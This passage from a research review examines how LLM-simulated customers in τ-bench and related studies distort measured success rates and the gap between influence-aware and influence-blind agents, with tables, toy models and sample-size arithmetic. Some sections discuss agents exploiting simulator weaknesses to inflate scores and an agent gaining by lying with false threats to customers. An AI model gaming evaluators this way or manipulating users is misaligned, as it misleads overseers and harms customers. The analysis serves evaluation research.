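| Survey answers | 97.4 | 74.3 | 72.1 | 72.7 | 61.6 |
| **User-Sim Index** | **92.7** | **76.0** | **73.5** | **60.3** | **46.9** |

The scores for people come from comparing the groups of participants with each other. DeepSeek-V3.1 was the best simulator, and HumanLM-opinion, one of the specially trained models, was the worst. More capable models weren't reliably better at playing customers. Gemini 3 Pro scored 67.6, below the older and smaller Gemini 2.0 Flash at 74.7. Claude Opus 4 scored 59.2.

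Claude 3.7 Sonnet talked very differently from a real customer, but its calibration error of 8.1 points was no larger than the error between groups of people. GPT-5.1 talked much more like a real customer but had an error of 17.2 points. A simulator can therefore sound unrealistic and still give roughly the right success rates. This is also weak evidence against the idea that politeness and tidy sentences make simulated customers easy.

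A bigger weakness for measuring influence is that the behaviour scores compare averages. A simulated customer could match people on every average and still respond to a particular reassurance or threat differently from a person. The scores don't test for this, although an influence-aware agent has to predict such responses. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that even the score for reacting to errors counts emotional or accusing messages anywhere in a conversation, whether or not the agent has just made a mistake.

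### When users disagree with the automatic score

The survey asked participants whether the agent had completed the task, and their answers often contradicted τ-bench's automated scores. Participants judged 70.6% of the conversations that scored 0 to be successful, and 33% of those that scored 1 to be failures or only partial successes. Their ratings of efficiency, smoothness and other qualities were almost the same whether a conversation scored 0 or 1.

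The program may still be right when the two disagree. Participants couldn't see the database, so they might not have noticed if a refund went to the wrong card. Correct refusals also cause disagreement. When participants said that a policy had prevented the agent from helping, the program gave the agent full marks 81% of the time, because the task required a refusal. But Zhu and colleagues' audit had already found faults in τ-bench's scoring, so some of the zeros are probably mistakes.

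Replacing participants' survey answers with a language model's would not solve the problem. GPT-5.1 rated the agent more human-like than participants did, by more than half the length of the rating scale. Its answers were also more favorable about using the agent again, but slightly less favorable about whether the task was complete.

The program and users' judgements could therefore give different measurements of a capability gap, even if every partner is a real person. Users' judgements aren't necessarily better, because an agent can influence them too.

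### Eighteen tasks in four countries

Zhou and colleagues covered the whole benchmark with participants from one country. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) used only 18 retail tasks but recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. To choose the tasks, they ran the retail benchmark five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer, then picked three tasks at each of six difficulty levels, defined by the number of successful runs from zero to five.

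Each participant did four tasks, two from the harder half and two from the easier half, with GPT-4o as the agent. Seshadri and colleagues removed names and personality descriptions from the instructions so that participants would write as they normally do. They recruited about 40 people for nearly every group they wanted to compare.

The agent succeeded 45.2% of the time with US participants. Its simulated success rate on the same tasks was 50%, because of how Seshadri and colleagues had chosen them. The calibration error was 15.1 points, larger than the difference of about five points between the overall rates, because the simulator understated success at some difficulty levels and overstated it at others, and these errors partly cancelled out in the overall rates.

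The results also depended on who the customer was. Seshadri and colleagues compared White participants who mostly speak Standard American English with Black participants who mostly speak African American Vernacular English.

| Age | Success, Standard American English | Success, African American Vernacular English | Calibration error, Standard | Calibration error, African American |
|---|---|---|---|---|
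| 18–34 | 49.2% | 41.0% | 13.0 | 18.9 |
| 35–54 | 52.2% | 39.9% | 11.3 | 21.6 |
| 55 and over | 52.1% | 33.4% | 14.5 | 20.5 |
| All | 50.6% | 39.4% | 11.7 | 20.3 |

The 11-point difference in success remained statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. The difference was largest among people aged 55 and over, at 19 points, but this comparison included only 22 speakers of African American Vernacular English.

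The cause of the difference is unclear. The two groups' messages were similar in average length and politeness. The groups differed most clearly in how often the agent took the right action but got a detail wrong, such as the item or the payment method. This happened in 39.0% of tasks for speakers of African American Vernacular English and 25.2% for speakers of Standard American English. The agent may have misread the dialect, but the groups also differed in race, so something else associated with race could be responsible.

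Differences between countries were smaller. Among participants aged 18 to 34, the agent succeeded 46.2% of the time in India, 43.7% in Nigeria and 43.5% in Kenya, and none of these differences was statistically significant. The simulator's calibration error was 18.9 points for Indian participants, as high as for young speakers of African American Vernacular English, compared with 17.6 points for Nigerian participants and 15.6 for Kenyan participants.

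Changing the simulator also changed the agent's score. In a separate test on all 115 retail tasks, the same GPT-4o agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some of the nine-point difference may be noise, since each figure varied by about three points between runs. The newer Claude model may also have seen the tasks during training. But someone who tested two agents with different simulators could easily mistake a gap this large for a difference between the agents.

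Seshadri and colleagues also read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people. The agent was solely responsible for 48.9% of the failures with simulated customers and 24.5% of those with people. The customer was solely responsible for 40.0% of the simulated failures and 62.2% of the human ones. A developer who relied on the simulator would therefore see proportionally more of the agent's mistakes and fewer of the misunderstandings that people introduce.

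### Do simulators understate success on hard tasks?

Seshadri and colleagues conclude that simulated customers make agents look worse than they are on hard tasks and better than they are on moderately difficult ones. On the three hardest tasks, the agent never succeeded in the five simulated runs but succeeded 30.8% of the time with US participants. At one moderate difficulty level, it succeeded in 60% of the simulated runs but only 39.0% of the time with people.

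How they chose the tasks exaggerates the first difference. They used the same five simulated runs to decide how hard each task was and to calculate the success rate with the simulator. An agent with a true success rate of 20% on a task has a 33% chance ($0.8^5$) of failing all five runs. Some tasks may therefore be at the bottom level only because of bad luck, and agents would do better on them in new runs with the same simulator. This is regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme results to be less extreme the next time.

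A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose the true success rates of the retail tasks are spread evenly between 0% and 100%. Tasks with $s$ successes in five runs then have an average true success rate of

$$\frac{s+1}{7}$$

On this assumption, tasks that failed all five runs would succeed in about 14% of new runs, and tasks that succeeded three times would succeed in about 57%. Regression to the mean would then explain nearly half of the 30.8-point difference on the hardest tasks, but only about three of the 21 points on the moderate ones.

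It also inflates the calibration error. Even if people behaved exactly like the simulator, the expected error would be about nine points by the same calculation. That is a large part of the 15.1 points measured for US participants and most of the 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English. The true success rates won't be spread perfectly evenly, so these estimates are approximate.

A proper check would use one set of simulated runs to choose the tasks and another to measure the simulator's success rate. Seshadri and colleagues reran the 18 tasks, but they instructed the customer to be less polite. Eleven tasks moved to a different difficulty level, which suggests that the original levels were unstable, though the new instruction may have caused some of the changes.

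Simulators may still understate success on some hard tasks. If, on a particular task, a simulator always makes one of the critical errors that Barres and colleagues found, the agent will always fail that task, but it could succeed with a person who avoids the error. With only three tasks at each level, though, one such task could produce much of the observed difference.

The difference between dialects doesn't have this problem, because it compares people with people on the same tasks. The calibration errors that Zhou and colleagues report should also be much less affected. Each task's difficulty level comes from its average success rate across all 31 simulators, so a few unlucky runs make little difference.

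### People following a script

Both studies asked people to pretend to be customers, so their results aren't a perfect guide to real customers either. In one of the 18 retail tasks, the customer wants a shorter bamboo skateboard and is supposed to choose the most expensive one because she believes that price means quality. If a participant forgets this and picks a cheaper board, the final database is wrong and the agent fails, even though a real customer who did the same would just have changed her mind. Some of the failures that Seshadri and colleagues blamed on human users may have happened this way, in which case the agent's reported success rate with people is too low.

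Other features of the studies could make it too high. Participants had no money tied up in an order and no flight to catch, so they had less reason than real customers to argue or give up. Zhou and colleagues also used GPT-5 to check whether participants had played their roles properly, and dropped the conversations that failed. This check agreed fairly well with one researcher's judgements, rejecting six of 40 acceptable conversations and accepting two of 11 unacceptable ones. But some rejected participants may have been confused or inventive in the same ways as real customers.

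### One agent's success rate and the difference between two agents

Each of these studies shows that a simulator gives the wrong success rate for one agent. The capability gap is a difference between two agents, and it can be correct even if both success rates are wrong. Its distortion is the gap measured with a simulator minus the gap measured with people. For an influence-aware agent $A$ and an influence-blind agent $B$, this is

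$$(A_{\text{sim}} - B_{\text{sim}}) - (A_{\text{people}} - B_{\text{people}})$$

which can be rearranged as

$$(A_{\text{sim}} - A_{\text{people}}) - (B_{\text{sim}} - B_{\text{people}})$$

Distortion is therefore the simulator's error for the aware agent minus its error for the blind one. Suppose that with real people the aware agent succeeds 64% of the time and the blind agent 49%, a gap of 15 points. If a simulator raises both rates by 14 points, to 78% and 63%, the gap is still 15 points. If it raises the aware agent's rate by 14 points and the blind agent's by 25, to 78% and 74%, the gap shrinks to four points.

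The τ-bench studies measure only one of these two errors, because people worked with a single agent in each. Zhou and colleagues also tested a second agent, Gemini 3.1 Pro, but only with five of the simulators. Those simulators ranked in almost the same order on the User-Sim Index with both agents. This suggests that the index doesn't depend heavily on the agent, but it doesn't show whether simulators and people would agree on which agent is better. The two studies can't be combined to find out, because they used different tasks and participants.

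### How much a difference can change when people are involved

Work on question answering provides better evidence on differences between agents. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) took 396 multiple-choice questions about mathematics, physics and moral judgements from a standard test of language models. It compared how well GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B answered the questions alone with how well people did when helped by each model. Some participants attempted each question before they could use the chatbot, while others had it from the start. All earned a ten-cent bonus for each correct answer.

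When the models worked alone and answered in ordinary text, GPT-4o was 25 percentage points more accurate than Llama. When people used the models, the difference fell to nine points for participants who had the chatbot from the start and five points for those who tried the question before using it.

People often didn't give the models the full question. For example, someone might ask which number rounds to 500 without listing the four options. Chang and colleagues looked at questions that GPT-4o always got right alone but that people got wrong with its help. In these conversations, GPT-4o gave the correct answer only 36% of the time, a wrong answer 21% of the time, and no clear answer 43% of the time. People also corrected some of the models' mistakes, which helped Llama more because Llama made more mistakes.

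Tests without a partner overstated how much better the stronger model was at helping people, so removing the partner can greatly change the difference between two agents even when their order stays the same. This result isn't evidence about simulators, but Chang and colleagues also tested whether simulated users could predict how accurate people would be on each question. The table shows the correlations on held-out questions.

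| Prediction based on | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| The model alone, answering in text | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| An earlier prompted simulator | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Chang and colleagues' simulator, prompted only | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| The same simulator, trained on real conversations | 0.63 | 0.65 |

The prompted simulators did not really improve on leaving the user out, and for Llama they were considerably worse. Before training, Chang and colleagues' simulator succeeded too often because it didn't make the mistakes people make, which fits what Zhou and colleagues found on τ-bench. Training on real conversations helped a lot. However, these correlations are calculated across questions within one model, so they don't show whether any of the simulators would have reproduced the smaller difference between GPT-4o and Llama.

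### Evidence on rankings

In *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) come closer to testing whether simulators can rank assistants. They collected 909 conversations in which 107 people worked with nine language models, either on a mathematics problem or on a document such as an email or blog post. People chose their own problems and topics and rated the assistant from 1 to 10. The researchers then used GPT-4o both to play the user with the same assistants and to rate the assistants in those conversations.

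Dou and colleagues divided each model's results by difficulty or document type, which gave 27 groups for each kind of task. They measured Spearman's rank correlation between the simulated and human ratings. This correlation is 1 when the groups are in the same order under both sets of ratings.

| Simulated user | Mathematics tutoring | Document writing |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted, with no profile | 0.61 | 0.55 |
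| Prompted, with the best kind of profile | 0.77 | 0.70 |

The profiles describe how each real user writes and interacts and, in the document tasks, what the user knows and prefers. Simulated students wrote about 90 words per message without profiles and about 24 with them, while real students wrote 16. Dou and colleagues conclude that simulators with profiles are a practical alternative to human evaluation, at less than 3% of the cost.

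This is considerably more positive than Seshadri and colleagues' conclusion that simulated users are unreliable, but the findings don't directly contradict each other. Seshadri and colleagues tested whether a simulator gives the right success rate, while Dou and colleagues tested whether its ratings rank assistants in the right order. A simulator that rates every assistant two points too high would fail the first test but pass the second.

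There are also two reasons to think that 0.77 and 0.70 are optimistic. A language model extracted the profiles from the same human conversations that the simulators were meant to reproduce, and a developer testing a new assistant wouldn't have those conversations. Dou and colleagues also tried several kinds of profile and reported the best for each task.

It is difficult to tell from the 27 groups how well the simulators rank the assistants. Some of the correlation may come from hard problems going worse than easy ones for both simulated and real people, whichever assistant helps. In the document tasks, people rated most of the models similarly, and only the two Phi-3 models stood out as worse. A simulator could get a fairly high correlation there by recognising those two, without being able to rank the other seven.

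Human ratings are also noisy. When two people worked with the same tutor on the same problem, they gave it different ratings 85% of the time, and in 35% of these pairs only one person reached the right answer. No simulator could match such ratings perfectly, so part of the shortfall from 1 comes from this noise. Using a model to give the ratings adds more error. Even when GPT-4o rated the original human conversations, its ratings correlated with people's at 0.83 for tutoring and 0.89 for the experience of writing a document.

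Dou and colleagues then used their best simulators to rank 18 assistants, and GPT-5 ranked first. But most of the 18 weren't among the nine assistants that people had rated, and the differences in scores were often tiny. In document writing, 17 of the 18 had average interaction ratings between 8.82 and 9.10. The earlier correlations give little reason to trust the order of assistants with scores that close.

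A simulator can rank agents correctly and still mismeasure the capability gap between them. If three agents succeed 40%, 50% and 60% of the time with people but 70%, 72% and 74% with a simulator, the rank correlation is 1, but the gap between the best and worst agents is 20 points with people and only four with the simulator. A company deciding whether an influence-blind agent is good enough needs to know the size of the gap as well as which agent performs better.

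The ranking from simulated partners can also be wrong. In the harder version of the persuasion game, people outperformed o3 at persuading a simple program but not at persuading humans. That program was a very unrealistic partner, though, so the result doesn't show how often ordinary simulators produce the wrong ranking.

### Reactions to a deliberately poor assistant

*ConvApparel* (Meshi, Balog and colleagues, 2026) tested simulators on the difference between a good shopping assistant and a deliberately bad one. The bad assistant was instructed to be unhelpful, subtly misread shoppers' requests and dwell on trivia, and it had a worse search system. The researchers randomly assigned most tasks to the good assistant and the rest to the bad one.

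897 paid participants had 4,146 conversations. They shopped for broad categories such as footwear and were told to choose as if shopping for themselves, so, unlike the τ-bench participants, they could follow their own tastes. Afterwards, they reviewed each conversation and reported how they had felt at every turn.

| Average report | Good assistant | Bad assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | 0.38 | 0.23 |
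| Frustration | 0.06 | 0.16 |
| Confusion | 0.06 | 0.10 |

Participants also accepted fewer recommendations from the bad assistant, though this difference wasn't statistically significant.

Meshi and colleagues then tested three simulators built on Google's Gemini models. The first had only written instructions, including one to leave if it felt too annoyed. The second also saw three similar human conversations before each reply. The third was trained on the human conversations.

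In the most useful test, the two simulators that learn from human conversations received only examples with the good assistant, then talked to the bad one. Both showed more frustration, asked for more clarification and accepted fewer recommendations, as people had. The simulator with only a written instruction adapted less realistically. This is a concern for τ-bench and similar benchmarks, because their simulated customers also rely on written instructions.

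Two of the three simulators responded to the worse assistant in roughly the right way, even though their text was easy to tell from human text. Meshi and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish human conversations from simulated ones, and it was right 99% of the time. On average, it gave conversations from the three simulators a 0.4% chance of being human. A simple program that used only single words and pairs of words was right 92% of the time.

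Of the studies here, this one comes closest to testing whether simulation distorts a difference between agents. The test is fairly easy, though, because almost any shopper would notice an assistant that keeps misunderstanding requests. An influence-blind assistant's failure may be harder to notice, since it might give accurate advice without adapting it to the shopper. The study also measured mainly how shoppers felt and behaved, not whether they ended up with clothes that suited them.

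Simulators can't report real frustration, so the researchers used a language model to estimate it from the conversations. On the human conversations, the model correctly found that people preferred the good assistant, but it exaggerated the difference compared with participants' own reports. Human readers were no better than the model at judging how individual shoppers had felt. A model with this bias could make the difference between two agents look too large even if every shopper were real.

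## How errors in simulated people change the measured gap

The same simulator error can make the capability gap look too small in one test and too large in another, so there is no standard correction.

### Customers who say too much

Suppose a task depends on one fact that only the partner knows. The partner volunteers it with probability $v$ and otherwise gives it with probability $q$ if the agent asks. An agent that has the fact succeeds with probability $p$, and an agent without it always fails. The influence-aware agent asks whenever the partner hasn't volunteered the fact, and the influence-blind agent never asks. Then

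$$\text{aware} = p\,[v + (1-v)q], \qquad \text{blind} = pv, \qquad \text{gap} = p(1-v)q$$

The table uses invented values for a talkative simulator and for more guarded people.

| Partner | $p$ | $v$ | $q$ | Aware agent | Blind agent | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.95 | 89% | 72% | 17 points |
| People | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 71% | 27% | 44 points |

The simulator adds 45 points to the blind agent's score but only 18 to the aware agent's, so the distortion in the gap between them is −27 points. A company that relied on the simulator might decide that the blind agent was good enough, then find that it failed almost three-quarters of customers.

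The simulator volunteers facts too often, which shrinks the gap because the blind agent gets them without asking. It also answers questions too readily, which widens the gap because each question is more likely to work. If the simulator volunteered the fact only 30% of the time, as people do, but still answered 95% of questions, its gap would be 60 points, which is 16 points too wide.

Most tasks need more than one fact. Suppose the agent needs all of them and the same probabilities apply to each fact independently. With the values above, the rounded results are:

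| Facts needed | Gap with simulator | Gap with people | Distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 | 44 | −27 |
| 2 | 31 | 48 | −17 |
| 3 | 41 | 42 | −1 |
| 4 | 50 | 34 | +15 |

The distortion in the measured gap changes sign when a task needs four facts, even with the same simulator. Even a talkative simulator rarely volunteers all four, so it helps the blind agent less. The aware agent succeeds with only 35% of people, because each fact is another chance for someone not to answer. A benchmark that mixes short and long tasks could therefore have almost no distortion on average and still mismeasure the gap badly on most of its tasks.

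The formula also treats $q$ as a property of the partner, although it depends partly on how the agent asks. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every User Says It All*, replaced random sentences in a simulated customer's replies with the word "inaudible", without the simulator knowing, and changed nothing else. With 40% of sentences hidden, one small agent's success on τ²-bench's retail tasks fell by 12.7 points. On a set of booking tasks, a warning that replies might be incomplete made agents ask five times as often after a hidden sentence, but success barely changed, rising by 1.9 points for an untrained agent and falling by 1.2 for a trained one. They also returned to 150 points in these conversations where a needed detail seemed to have been lost, and found that a single request at the right moment recovered far more than asking every time something was hidden. An experimenter should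 therefore estimate $q$ separately for each agent, from the questions it asks.

### Customers who do as they are told

Compliance causes a similar problem. Suppose a phone works if and only if the customer switches off airplane mode, which happens with these invented probabilities.

| What the agent does | People | Simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Says nothing | 10% | 0% |
| Asks clumsily | 50% | 97% |
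| Asks skilfully | 80% | 99% |

In both cases below, the aware agent asks skilfully. If the blind agent says nothing, the gap is 70 points with people and 99 with the simulator, so the simulator overstates it by 29 points. If the blind agent asks clumsily out of habit, the gap is 30 points with people and two with the simulator, so the simulator understates it by 28 points. These errors occur because an obedient simulator makes any request look valuable and hides the difference between a good request and a bad one. Evaluators need to know what the blind agent says to tell whether the simulator overstates or understates the gap.

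Some evidence suggests that ordinary simulators are this easy to lead. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) had a simulated user ask a question, and the assistant replied that it didn't know and suggested another topic. When GPT-4o played the user, it stuck to its original question only 71% of the time. In a second test, the user asked a multiple-choice question and the assistant asked the user to answer it. GPT-4o took on the assistant's role and attempted an answer 61% of the time.

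Simulated users can also be too easily satisfied. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) describes two agents that were supposed to deliver image files. One left an empty workspace, but the simulated user called both agents' work "perfect".

Simulators can push back more often than real users do. Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, took real chatbot conversations in which the assistant had either challenged or endorsed something the user said, and compared the user's next message with a simulator's. Real users pushed back 20.5% of the time after a challenge and 8.2% after an endorsement. One simulator based on a GPT model pushed back 27.1% of the time in both cases. For measuring influence, the excess pushback matters less than the fact that its rate was the same whichever stance the assistant took.

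That simulator did react to whether the assistant was right. After a challenge, it disputed 49% of positions judged incorrect and 21% of those judged correct, while real users disputed 24% and 19%. A false threat, such as telling John Smith that he will lose his number, might work less well on this simulator than on people, so a benchmark that used the simulator could understate how much an influence-aware agent gains by lying. Another GPT-based simulator and two based on Claude reacted to the assistant's stance much as people did, so the fault lies in particular simulators and experimenters have to check each one.

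### Customers who never leave

Huang's comparison covers only users who replied. Some of the most annoyed users presumably left without replying, and simulators are bad at reproducing that. Naous and colleagues tested whether simulators ended conversations where real users had. On a 0-to-100 scale that combines precision and recall, GPT-4o scored 1.4 and the best prompted model scored 15.3.

Suppose each question gives the customer a 5% chance of leaving. A blind agent works through a fixed list of eight questions, while an aware agent asks only the three that matter. Both solve 80% of problems if the customer stays. About 66% of customers would stay through eight questions and 86% through three, so the agents would succeed 53% and 69% of the time. With a simulated customer that never leaves, both would score 80% and the 16-point gap would disappear. These numbers are invented too, and the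 error could also widen the gap. If the aware agent was the one that kept pressing, perhaps to persuade a reluctant customer, a simulated customer that never leaves would inflate its score more than the blind agent's.

Giving simulated customers a fixed chance of leaving is probably too simple. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) trained an assistant using a simple model of impatience, then tested it on people. Participants answered fewer questions with the trained assistant, a pattern the impatience model was not designed to capture. The paper suggests that people may stop once they feel they have communicated enough, and keep going while something important is still missing. If so, a customer's patience depends on the agent, and a simulator would need to track what the customer still wants to say.

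### Customers who don't learn

Simulated pupils may already know what the tutor is teaching, which could hide the benefit of adapting to them. The gap with real people could also shrink over time as they learn, for example when a customer who has called support a few times learns what to mention. If that raised $v$ from 0.3 to 0.6 in the one-fact example, the gap with people would fall from 44 points to 25, but a simulator that starts each call afresh would show no change.

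Both effects are conjectures. Carroll and colleagues suspected that people had learned to work around the habits of the *Overcooked* agents, but didn't measure how much this changed the difference between agents.

### Agents and simulators from the same family

If the same language model plays both the agent and the customer, the agent may predict the customer's responses unusually well, because the customer is persuaded by the same things the agent predicts will be persuasive. This would help an influence-aware agent more than an influence-blind one and inflate the measured gap between them.

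There is little evidence that the measured gap grows when the agent and the simulated person run on related models. Seshadri and colleagues found that a GPT-4o agent's results varied less between runs when GPT-4o also played the customer (a standard deviation of 1.2 points) than when Claude Sonnet 3.7 did (3.3 points). They suggest that closer alignment between the two models may make results more stable. With three runs each, the difference could easily be chance, and more stable results don't imply a larger gap. Hwang and colleagues' trained agents lost much of their advantage outside self-play, but their self-play partners had received the same training, so the use of related models need not be the reason.

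A small experiment could test this conjecture, using an aware agent, a blind agent and a simulator from each of two model families. If the gap were consistently larger when the agent and simulator came from the same family, that would support the conjecture.

### Weaknesses that an agent can exploit

There is much better evidence that agents can learn behaviour that works only on a simulator. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one small assistant with different simulators, keeping the judges and training method the same. Training with an ordinary role-playing simulator raised the assistant's reward. But when 283 people compared the resulting assistants, they preferred the copy trained with that simulator to the untrained original only 50.6% of the time (±4.2 points). The copy trained with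 a simulator that had learned from real users' messages won 58.1% of the time.

If an experimenter trained an aware agent with the role-playing simulator and measured the gap with the same simulator, the agent's higher reward would count towards the gap although real people saw no benefit. Suh and colleagues attribute the lack of benefit to differences between how the simulator and real people behave. This is a broader problem than deliberate trickery, but it would have the same effect on the gap. They also found that assistants trained with role-playing simulators did much worse with the simulator trained on real messages. Testing agents with a simulator they haven't trained with is therefore a useful check that doesn't require human participants.

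Overfitting to a simulator doesn't always follow a consistent pattern. In an exploratory test by Bao and colleagues, agents trained with a smaller or larger simulator each did better with their own simulator after four rounds of training, but this pattern had reversed after eight.

An agent can also benefit from a simulator's poor memory without training. In *Reliable User Simulation in Complex Multi-Step Workflows* (2026), the same simulator completed 62.8% of workflows when the assistant reported only success or failure, and 92.8% when the assistant restated what it had just tried. For example, a simulated user who had to try five car models when booking a taxi gave up after three unless the assistant kept repeating the last one tried. An aware agent might restate details to help a forgetful customer. This would raise its score with the simulator by up to 30 points, but most people can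 remember which three cars they have tried and would not need the reminders.

### Making simulators more difficult

The obvious fix for a simulated customer that is too easy to deal with is to make it less cooperative. *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (2025) does this with four behaviours drawn from marketing research and studies of chatbot users: asking for services that don't exist, going off on tangents, losing patience and sending incomplete messages. These behaviours help show what makes an agent fail. To measure the gap, though, the simulated customer also has to behave this way as often as real people do and in response to the same things.

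Instructions are an unreliable way to make simulators behave more like people. Zhou and colleagues prompted GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, push back and show frustration after errors. They based the prompt on their own comparison of people and simulators, and tried it on 50 τ-bench tasks.

| Measure | People | Ordinary prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
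| Polite messages | 11% | 44% | 28% |
| Share of words in the first two messages | 32% | 43% | 38% |
| Messages expressing uncertainty | 6% | 7% | 13% |
| Messages expressing emotion | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Calibration error (points) | – | 18 | 29 |
| User-Sim Index | – | 70.9 | 64.6 |

The new prompt made the simulator less polite and less hasty, as intended, but also made it express uncertainty far too often. The simulator showed emotion less often, even though the prompt asked for frustration. The User-Sim Index fell, and the agent's success rates with the simulator moved further from its success rates with people. This was one prompt for one model, so a better prompt might still work.

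Models playing users also respond very differently to the same instruction. Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2026) found in *RealUserSim* that a τ-bench instruction to be "extremely distraught" made Llama 3 write stage directions about sobbing and choking back tears, whereas GPT-4o just said that it was really upset. Removing all such instructions raised the agent's average success on retail tasks from 61.4% to 68.4%. Some of τ-bench's difficulty therefore comes from melodramatic simulated users, and an aware agent that learned to soothe them might gain little with real customers.

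Hiding sentences, as Bao and colleagues do, limits how much information reaches the agent without changing the simulator's personality, knowledge or goals. The method reproduces only lost information, but an experimenter can vary how much is hidden and measure how the gap changes. This is a cleaner test than asking a model to be vague, which may also change the simulated person's mood and wishes.

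### Training simulators on real users

The other approach is to train the simulator on what people write. Naous and colleagues used about 384,000 conversations between people and ChatGPT to train a model to produce the user's side from a short summary of what the user wanted. They started from a base model, which hadn't yet been trained to act as an assistant. The resulting model, UserLM-8b, stuck to its question 95% of the time when the assistant suggested another topic, compared with 71% for GPT-4o. It scored 63.5 for ending conversations at the right point.

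A GPT-4o assistant's score on 65 mathematics and programming tasks fell from 74.6% to 57.4% when UserLM-8b replaced GPT-4o as the simulated user. Naous and colleagues regard the lower figure as more realistic. They may be right, but they had no people attempt the same tasks, so the score with real users could lie between the two figures or outside that range. UserLM-8b also added demands that weren't in the task more often than GPT-4o did (43.8% against 1.1%), which may have caused some of the failures. On τ-bench, Zhou and colleagues gave UserLM-8b a User-Sim Index of 62.0, below GPT-4o's 71.2.

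In *HumanLM*, Wu, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that copying users' words isn't enough. Their simulator first generates an underlying state, such as the user's stance or emotion, and then the reply. Training rewards states that a language-model judge finds consistent with what the real user wrote. This is promising for measuring influence, since a threat or a reassurance works by changing such a state. However, the judge infers the states from text, and a state can fit one reply without predicting how the person would have answered a different message. One version of the simulator, HumanLM-opinion, did very badly on Zhou and colleagues' index, but that may be because a simulator of opinions is poorly suited to tasks such as returning a water bottle.

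Zhu, Tan and colleagues used a general-purpose model to simulate users and gave it profiles of real ones. Each profile lists up to 15 habits, such as leaving out final punctuation, and includes examples from the person's messages where possible. With profiles, a GPT-4o judge found the simulated user consistent with the real one in 45.3% of comparisons, up from 24.2% without them. More than half of the comparisons still failed, and no people checked the judge's verdicts.

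The profiles lowered average success on τ-bench by only 3.2 points on airline tasks and 3.5 on retail tasks, but the changes for individual simulators ranged from a 15.5-point fall to a 7.3-point rise. Some falls had little to do with the agent's skill. In one task, the simulated customer was supposed to insist on a refund five times and then give up without cancelling. A hesitant person's profile made the simulator sound more like a person, but also made it easier to influence than the task allowed, and it agreed to cancel at the first attempt.

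Newer simulators get closer to people on some measures. *OdysSim* (2026) reports that a trained simulator scored 93.2 for its reactions on Zhou and colleagues' index, almost the same as people, though that score still compares only averages.

In *MIMESIS*, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) trained a user simulator partly on users' reports of why they wrote each message and what they thought of the reply. They also trained it to show 13 realistic habits, including refusing to clarify and gradually changing its goals. In their τ-bench test, the agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and 82% to 84% of the time when three leading general-purpose models played the user. With purpose-built simulators, its success rate stayed within 10.3 points of the human figure.

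That comparison may involve two different agents. Phan and colleagues say the agent was GPT-5.5, but 63.6% is exactly what Zhou and colleagues measured with GPT-5.2. If the figure came from the older study, part of the apparent inflation is due to GPT-5.5 being better.

These repairs are all meant to produce realistic messages, realistic success rates or better training. None of the experiments checks whether the repaired simulator gives the right difference in score between an influence-aware agent and an influence-blind one. A repair that makes both agents' scores more realistic could still make the measured gap less accurate if it corrects the aware agent's score by more than the blind agent's.

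### Crossing agents with partners

*User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems* (2023) treats a simulator's ability to help compare systems as a major test of its quality. To apply this test to the capability gap, evaluators would run the same two agents with several simulators and with people, then compare the gap between the agents in each case. *Imperfectly Cooperative Human-AI Interactions* (2026) used a similar overall design, varying the same five features of an AI agent in simulations and in a parallel study with people.

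The aware and blind agents should be copies of one model, trained as described earlier so that only the aware agent gets credit for influencing its partner. A scripted agent is a useful second blind control. The simulators should come from several model families, at least one different from the agents' own, and should include one trained on users' messages. None should be the simulator used to train the agents. A partner whose actions are fixed in advance would reveal differences in the agents' general skill.

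Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing agents broadly with simulators, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from every domain. The experimenter should choose that set using separate simulated runs, to avoid the regression to the mean that affected Seshadri and colleagues' comparison. Each person gets one of the two agents at random, and a program scores the outcome without access to the agent's identity.

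Some invented results show how to read such an experiment.

| Partner | Aware agent | Blind agent | Gap | Distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator A | 85% | 74% | 11 | −9 |
| Simulator B | 60% | 42% | 18 | −2 |
| Simulator C | 78% | 50% | 28 | +8 |
| People | 68% | 48% | 20 | – |

Simulator B's success rates are both off by six to eight points, but its gap is nearly right. The three simulators' average gap is 19 points, very close to the human gap, but only because the errors of A and C cancel, which they might not do on a different set of tasks.

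The experimenter can also use the conversations to explain the distortion, by recording for each necessary fact whether the partner volunteered it, whether the agent asked and whether the partner answered. This gives estimates of $v$ and $q$ for people and for each simulator. If those estimates account for most of the distortion, adjusting how readily the simulator shares information may fix it. Otherwise, the cause is probably something else, such as impatience or an unrealistic reaction to the agent's tone.

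### How many people this takes

Suppose the two agents' true success rates with people are $a$ and $b$. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, each agent needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[a(1-a)+b(1-b)]}{(a-b)^2}$$

independent participants. For rates of 55% and 45%, this gives

$$n = \frac{7.84 \times 0.495}{0.01} \approx 390$$

so detecting a 10-point gap takes about 780 people. A 20-point gap centred on 50% would take about 95 per group, and a five-point gap more than 1,500.

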